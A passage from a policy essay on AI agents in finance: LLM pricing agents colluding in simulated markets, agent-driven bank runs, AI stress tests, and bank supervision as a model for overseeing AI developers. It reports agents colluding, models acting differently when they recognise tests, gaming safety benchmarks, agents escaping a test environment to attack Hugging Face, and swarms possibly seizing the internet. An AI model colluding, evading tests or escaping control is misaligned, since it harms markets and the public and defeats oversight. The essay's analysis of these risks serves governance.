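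A pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) suggests that such behaviour might be hard to undo. In each of five simulated markets, two agents running on GPT-6-Luna set the price of a product and kept notes on what had happened. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. After 30 periods, the agents in three markets were colluding at prices near the monopoly level, and prices in the other two markets were above it.

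The researchers then continued each market for ten more periods, in three versions. The figures below cover the three colluding markets together.

| Change after period 30 | Periods in which both agents kept to the collusive price range |
|---|---|
| Same two agents | 30 of 30 |
| One agent replaced by a fresh one | 9 of 30 |
| Both agents replaced | 1 of 30 |

Replacing the agents ended the collusion, but it did so by raising prices. The new agents opened above the monopoly price, near the maximum they had been shown. A supervisor who ordered a bank to wipe its agent's memory could get the same result.

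Five markets are a small sample, and two sellers can coordinate far more easily than the dozens of firms that trade a popular share. The design of an experiment can also make collusion look easier than it is. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers running on GPT-4.1 colluded sooner, and at higher prices, when the researchers pressed them to make more profit. But each agent could trade only one lot per round. *Sticky Collusion*, which reused this kind of market for a second pilot, points out that a seller with one lot gains nothing by undercutting the others. Real market makers can win a lot of business by undercutting rivals, so agents in real markets would have more reason to compete.

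### Customers' agents and bank runs

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. AI agents played no part in the run. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which simulates depositors with language models, uses the bank's balance sheet to explain why joining a run can be rational. The bank owed depositors $173.1 billion and had $13 billion in liquid assets. If it had to sell its other $174 billion of assets quickly at 85 cents on the dollar, it would have $160.9 billion, or 93 cents for each dollar of deposits. A customer who expects the others to stay is therefore better off staying and earning interest, but one who expects them to leave is better off withdrawing first. The standard theory of bank runs cannot predict whether customers will stay or run.

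Agents could turn one outcome into the other within minutes. If they controlled 20% of that bank's deposits and moved them in an hour, the bank would have to pay out $34.6 billion. After using up its liquid assets, it would have to sell $25.4 billion of other assets for $21.6 billion, losing $3.8 billion, perhaps before its managers had met. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned on 16 November that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

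According to Business Quarter, the FPC made a similar point later that month and added that this could happen even when each agent works as intended. Thousands of customers might ask their agents to keep their savings at the best rate available from a safe bank. One bad headline could lead all the agents to decide in the same minute that a bank was no longer safe.

Agents might also be less likely than their owners to withdraw money in a panic. The US government insures deposits up to $250,000, so an agent that correctly applied the rules would have no reason to move a smaller balance because the bank might fail. The danger is greater with companies' accounts, which can exceed the limit. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above it.

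Banks' restrictions on outside agents keep this risk small for now. But a common system for agent payments, such as the one the Mills Review recommended, would also make it easier for agents to withdraw money quickly. The system's designers could reduce the risk by letting banks cap the share of a balance that an agent may move in a day without asking the customer.

### What central banks and the IMF conclude

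In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the FPC identified four ways AI could threaten financial stability: banks' and insurers' own decisions, trading, failures at AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. In March 2026 it found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that would endanger the system. One important reason was that firms considered the technology too hard to interpret and predict for their most important decisions. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, once firms changed that judgement as models improved.

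The committee also said it could not leave the matter to firms, because a firm that uses trading agents keeps the profits, while everyone in the market is harmed if prices become more prone to sharp moves. The committee can make recommendations to the PRA and the FCA, which must follow them or explain why not. In March it only asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and markets.

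By November the committee still thought firms were making limited use of agents in systemically important functions, but it wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control agents, individually or in groups. Shared technologies and suppliers were also tying financial firms more closely together.

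European Central Bank (ECB) Vice President Boris Vujčić named concentrated technology providers, cyber threats and changes in how AI companies raise money as risks to stability, according to EconoTimes. In May 2024, ECB economists warned that wide use of the same AI could increase herding. In its October 2024 report on global financial stability, the IMF expected AI to make markets more efficient but also faster and possibly more volatile under stress, and suggested that authorities consider new trading halts. Its more recent work on AI and cybersecurity is mainly about how an attack could spread through shared suppliers.

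These institutions broadly agree, but they are mostly reasoning about what could happen, so their agreement shouldn't count as several separate observations. None of them has reported a market crash or bank run caused by AI agents.

### Stress tests

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor checks whether each bank would have enough capital to survive an imaginary recession. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

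Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in a letter that lawmakers published in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and simulating how trading agents might herd. Only the simulations deal directly with the kind of shock the MPs had in mind, but they test imaginary firms, and Breeden did not promise in the letter to run the AI-specific test of real ones.

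The simulations are part of Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less correlated. According to BIS's outline, they also plan to study amplification under stress and ways to shape the agents' behaviour. The project could therefore fill the biggest gap in the laboratory evidence.

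A test of real firms would need several rounds, because each firm's sales change the prices that the others see. The Bank has run such exercises with people, who said what they would do and then learned what others had done. With agents, it could ask ten firms for copies of the systems they use, show every copy the same fall in prices, add up the sales, work out the new price and repeat. It could run thousands of rounds this way, whereas people have time for only a few.

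The weakness of this approach is that agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech, mentions evidence that some models do. The Bank could make the test harder to recognise by mixing its scenarios with ordinary trading days.

### Trading halts and diverse models

Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. US stock exchanges already stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. A halt interrupts the cycle of falling prices and selling, and gives people time to find out what the agents are doing. But if nobody changes the agents during the halt, they may carry on selling when the market reopens. Halts are much less suitable for deposits, because a bank that stopped withdrawals would confirm its customers'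 fears.

She also suggests building public policy goals into agents' objectives. For example, an agent could sell more slowly when the whole market is falling. A firm that did this alone would sell later than its rivals and at worse prices, so this approach would probably work only if regulators required it of all firms.

The remaining option is for banks to use different models, and the effect depends on how many models they use. If each model has a 1% chance of making a given error and the models fail independently, the chance that all ten banks make that error is 1% when they share one model and 0.01% when they are split between two.

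| Models in use | Banks on each | Chance that five or more banks err on one day | Chance that all ten err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 1 | 0.000002% | Practically zero |

Adding a second model makes a failure at all ten banks a hundred times rarer, but it doubles the chance of a failure at five or more, because either model can fail. This is an improvement only if the system can cope with losing the agents at half its banks. With five models, both risks become very small.

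Real models would not fail so independently. Barr worried that traders rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, and more capable models have been found to fail together more often, which suggests that the problem could grow. Using different models is also a doubtful remedy for collusion, since the double auction study found that groups of sellers on different models were sometimes at least as prone to collude as groups on the same one.

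A bank choosing a model has little reason to consider this risk, because it benefits from picking the best one even if nine other banks have picked it too. Supervisors could at least require large banks to keep a tested backup from a different developer, so that they would not all have to wait for the same company to fix a flaw.

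## Bank supervision as a model for overseeing AI developers

Financial supervisors can require a bank to keep a backup model, but they have little influence over how developers train the models that banks use. Even when authorities designate a supplier for direct oversight, their powers cover only its services to financial firms. Some people therefore want governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents could repeat the July attack on Hugging Face with far worse results.

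### Eight parts and their counterparts

| Part | What it does in banking | Counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A company needs permission to take deposits and can lose it | A company needs permission to train or deploy the most capable models |
| Resident examiners | Government examiners work inside the largest banks all year | Examiners have continuous access to models, staff and training records |
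| Internal lines of defence with independent audit | A risk department checks the business, and auditors check both | A safety team checks the researchers, and auditors check both |
| Stricter duties for systemically important firms | The largest banks hold more capital and face closer examination | The largest developers face more testing and tighter security rules |
| Stress tests | Supervisors estimate each bank's losses in an imaginary recession | Testers try to make each model help with an attack or evade its monitors |
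| Incident reporting | Banks tell supervisors about serious failures and attacks | Developers report agents that misbehave and thefts of model weights |
| Capital buffers | Shareholders' money absorbs losses before depositors lose anything | Insurance or reserves pay for damage |
| International coordinating board | The FSB brings national authorities together | A similar board brings national AI authorities together |

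A government can tell who needs a banking licence because taking deposits is easy to recognise. But a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without selling it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, so a licence required only for releasing models might not have covered them. An AI licence would probably also have to cover large training runs and internal use.

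Licensing can also protect existing companies from competition, though regulation was probably a minor cause of the fall in new US banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Authorities approved more than 100 new banks in a typical year before the crisis, but only a handful a year in the decade after it. Adams and Gramlich (2016) estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened anyway, because of low interest rates and weak demand.

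Internal lines of defence are easier to copy because a company can set them up without a new law. At a bank, the managers who make loans are responsible for the risks, a separate risk department sets limits on them, and internal auditors examine both and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies this model to AI companies. For example, a research team could be responsible for the risks of a training run, and a safety team could have the power to stop it. Auditors would check whether the safety team had ever tried to use that power and what happened when it did.

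The FSB publishes a yearly list of about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. These banks must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-adjusted assets. An equivalent list for AI would be short, since the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counted roughly five frontier labs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that special duties should apply to large developers as companies, not to individual models, and suggested spending on AI research as a possible threshold.

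METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already tried reviewing whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. It sent each company a private report, as a bank examiner would, and then published a joint report that included private information only if the companies had agreed to disclose it.

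Stress tests are useful partly because every large bank faces the same scenario, which makes the results comparable. AI developers mostly choose their own safety tests. An authority could give every developer's model the same tests and keep the questions secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them.

AI developers generally have longer than banks to report serious incidents, even though AI can cause harm quickly. A US bank must tell its federal supervisor about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. California gives large AI developers 15 days, ten times as long, to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A framework for federal law that Anthropic proposed in June would also allow 15 days for serious security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new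 essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest imitation of bank supervision so far began on 15 October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to resident bank examiners. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, require some redactions.

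OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards, and plans to test the company's monitoring too.
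- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that these assessors get much less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Goodfire's role in particular is closer to a consultant's than an examiner's.

| | Resident bank examiner in the US | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
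|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | The government | A nonprofit | An outside evaluator |
| Number of people | Often dozens at the largest banks | Six | Six |
| Basis for access | Law | Anthropic's commitment | An agreement for four months |
| Publishes findings | Normally no | Yes, with redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
| Can require changes | Yes, through the supervisor | No | No |

METR is more open than a bank supervisor in that it publishes its main conclusions, but outsiders may not be able to check them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say which of its findings depended on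 it.

Bank examiners keep almost everything secret, but they report serious weaknesses to supervisors who can issue orders to the bank. If METR finds a serious weakness at Anthropic, its main remedy is publicity, so redactions weaken METR much more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. A US bank has no comparable control over how examiners use what its employees tell them, and obstructing a federal bank examination is a crime.

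### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It provides for controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). These measures resemble a bank's internal lines of defence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although the signatories called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

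The White House has since set deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, at first they can check whether a company follows its stated practices, but not whether those practices are adequate.

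An auditor hired by a company also does a different job from a supervisor. An audit opinion covers whether a bank's accounts are fairly presented, not whether the bank is safe. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit opinion in February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. This doesn't prove that KPMG made a mistake, but it does show that a firm can pass an audit while in serious danger.

### Proposals for binding oversight

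In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which appeared on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details, several of which have equivalents in banking:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
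- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or a company's internal training and use, through a defined administrative process.
- Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before helping to build the next one.
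- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit has a parallel in banking, where supervisors sometimes stop a bank from growing until its controls catch up. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The cap stayed in place until June 2025. A limit on how quickly a developer may use its newest model for research would apply the same idea to capabilities instead of assets.

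Anthropic's June framework also addressed "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient auditor. According to The Decoder, evaluators would receive ratings, and an outside system would assign evaluators to developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out these proposals, asks governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have funding and enough access to models.

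Anthropic has an interest in its own proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this concern because it would let a government block Anthropic's own models. Stanton quotes Amodei as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A leading company could still gain from rules that slow its rivals, so legislators have good reason to seek the details of such rules from someone else.

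The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and CAISI can finish 20 evaluations a year. Ten of the year's 30 models would then reach the public without a completed evaluation, even though the developers had followed the rules.

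Several scholars have proposed international bodies. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, called for a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled partly on the FSB, to help governments respond when AI threatens international stability. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation that would certify whether countries regulate AI to an agreed standard. Countries could then refuse to trade AI products and components with those that failed.

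A board like the FSB would be much easier to agree on, since its decisions would not be binding. China and the United States both belong to the FSB, so rivalry between them does not rule out such a body. But the FSB coordinates authorities that can already examine banks and require them to change, and few countries have an authority with those powers over AI developers. National supervisors probably need to come first, because without them the members of an AI board would have little to coordinate.

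### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Comparing closely supervised banks with other banks to measure the effect of supervision is misleading, because supervisors spend more time on large and risky banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. The largest banks in each of the twelve districts get more of the supervisors' time, so a medium-sized bank that is among the largest in its district can get more attention than a very similar bank that ranks much lower in another.

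In a matched comparison of such banks, those that received more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and more stable results, and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or make less profit. This is encouraging for the supervision of AI developers because it suggests that closer oversight can reduce risk without much cost to the business.

However, the study compared more supervision with less, and every bank in it was already subject to the same laws and threat of enforcement. It cannot show what happens when examiners have no enforcement powers, as METR's had none at Anthropic. Its authors worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, although their results don't depend on supervisors' opinions of their own work.

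Bank ratings also depend on who the examiners work for. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-licensed US banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. If two government agencies with similar rules can differ this much, evaluators that AI developers choose themselves might differ even more.

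The best-documented recent failure is Silicon Valley Bank. *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, blamed the bank's managers first but also strongly criticized its supervisors.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Issued six findings about how the bank managed its ready cash |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
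| Summer 2022 | Lowered its management rating and began preparing an enforcement action |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding about its exposure to interest rates |
| March 2023 | The bank failed before they had delivered the enforcement action |

When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had found many of the bank's problems but underestimated how serious some were. They then gave the bank time to fix the problems, and spent more than seven months preparing an action they never issued. The review also blamed looser rules after 2018 and a shift in policy that made supervisors less assertive.

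Stress tests would not have helped much at Silicon Valley Bank. It had grown so quickly that it was not due to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024. The main scenarios at the time also assumed a recession with falling interest rates, but the bank got into trouble because rates rose. Tests of AI models have the same weakness, since they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

About sixteen months passed between the findings of late 2021 and the bank's failure. In September 2026 Amodei worried that a badly behaved swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. If that is roughly right, an AI supervisor as slow as the Federal Reserve would probably act too late. A supervisor would need the power to stop a training run before disputes over its findings were resolved.

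### The argument for transfer and the objections to it

The argument is that outsiders suffer much of the harm when a powerful AI system goes wrong, so the public is entitled to have examiners inside the company. Critics can reply that banks accept examiners in return for government deposit insurance and emergency loans from central banks, and that supervision protects taxpayers from the losses. AI developers have no such guarantee, so on this view the government has no more right to put examiners in their offices than in a car maker's.

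This objection is better at explaining how bank supervision came about than at showing what could justify supervision elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, because an accident could kill people who never bought electricity from the plant. AI resembles a nuclear plant more than a bank in this respect. But deposit insurance also gives bank supervisors leverage, because a bank that loses it can hardly stay in business. A government would have to create equivalent leverage over AI developers by law.

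Another premise is that examiners could tell when a developer was becoming dangerous. Bank examiners can express many risks in money. If a bank has $10 billion of capital and might lose $6 billion in a recession, it should survive, and anyone can compare it with other banks. There is no common unit for the risks at an AI developer, such as a stolen model, a faked test result or an agent that hides its intentions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A model may also score well on a safety benchmark only because it learned in training to game the benchmark.

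Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure. If a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 realistic test runs, statisticians can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one run in 1,000. If the developer runs it a million times a day, it could still misbehave in almost 1,000 runs daily. The limit does not hold if the model can tell that it is being tested.

Supporters can reply that much of what bank examiners do has little to do with money. They check whether the risk department is independent, whether managers fixed what they promised to fix, and whether staff ran the tests the bank's own policy requires. Examiners could do the same at an AI developer now. They could find out who had access to the model's weights, whether anyone had switched off the monitoring, and how many warnings the safety team had closed without investigating. This reply supports using examiners to check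 whether a developer keeps its promises, but not to certify that its model is safe. Cotra's worry that auditing is getting ahead of the science applies mainly to certification.

Bank rules also depend on a firm being able to set aside enough to pay for its mistakes. If a bank has capital worth a tenth of its assets, those assets can lose a tenth of their value before depositors are at risk. Amodei estimated that a rogue swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A developer with $30 billion in reserve could cover only a tenth of $300 billion in damage, and no sum would compensate for deaths in a pandemic.

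Reserves or insurance could still pay for smaller accidents, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless developers more. For catastrophes, the way bank supervisors respond to falling capital is a more useful model. Under a 1991 US law, they must impose tighter restrictions on a bank as its capital falls below set thresholds, and must normally close it within 90 days once capital is critically low. An AI supervisor could likewise decide in advance which test results would stop a training run or cut off a model's internet access, so that no one would have to persuade the chief executive at the time.

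Such thresholds are only as reliable as the measures they are based on. Silicon Valley Bank appeared to have plenty of capital until shortly before it failed, because the official ratio left out most of the losses on its bonds. The measures for AI are newer and worse, so a supervisor should also be able to act before a model crosses any threshold.

It is also doubtful whether governments could find enough examiners who understand the models, since people who do can earn far more at the companies they would examine. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reported that METR had about 35 employees, only a fraction of whom evaluated models directly, while Anthropic had thousands. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

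The small number of developers makes this problem more manageable than it looks. Forty examiners at each of five companies would make 200 people. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $100 million a year, or $20 million per company. The OCC already charges banks for their own supervision. An AI supervisor could charge developers in the same way and pay its examiners more than a normal government salary. Recruiting 200 good people would still take years. Access alone would not be enough either. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes.

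Even skilled examiners may become too close to the company they oversee, a problem known as capture. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described staff who deferred too readily to the banks. Some of the people interviewed thought examiners placed inside a bank soon began to share the bank's views.

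Gyges makes a harsher version of this criticism about METR. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from developers for its work but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges argues is worth a lot of money. Some of its funding came through a programme backed by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. But a bank examiner with similar ties would probably not be allowed to take the job.

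Most of these complaints are reasons to copy bank supervision more completely. The OCC moves the lead examiner at each large bank to another post after about five years. US law bars senior examiners who recently had lead responsibility for a bank from working for it for a year after they leave their agency. Banks also cannot opt out of supervision, so a similar law for AI developers would answer Gyges's point that Anthropic can end METR's access. Rotation would be harder with only five developers, since an examiner would soon have examined all of them. But having an outside body assign evaluators, as Anthropic proposed in June, would at least stop a company from choosing evaluators friendly to it.

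The last objection is that finance is a strange model for overseeing AI developers, because so much of its approach to AI is voluntary. The FSB presents its practices as options to choose from, the OCC's framework does not bind banks, and the US model risk guidance excludes agents. The newsletter article *The Diligence Wall* points out that Anthropic launched ten finance agents while that gap remained. If bank supervisors have not written binding rules for the agents that banks use, they may have little guidance to offer on overseeing the companies that build them.

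This criticism of the recent texts is fair, but they are only part of the system. A bank that ignores the OCC's framework and loses customers' money still faces examiners who can see its records, a supervisor who can order it to stop, and a court that can enforce the order. The White House accord is only a promise, so a developer that ignores it faces no comparable enforcement. A legislature copying bank supervision should therefore start with compulsory access and the power to stop a training run, and could leave much of the detail to guidance.
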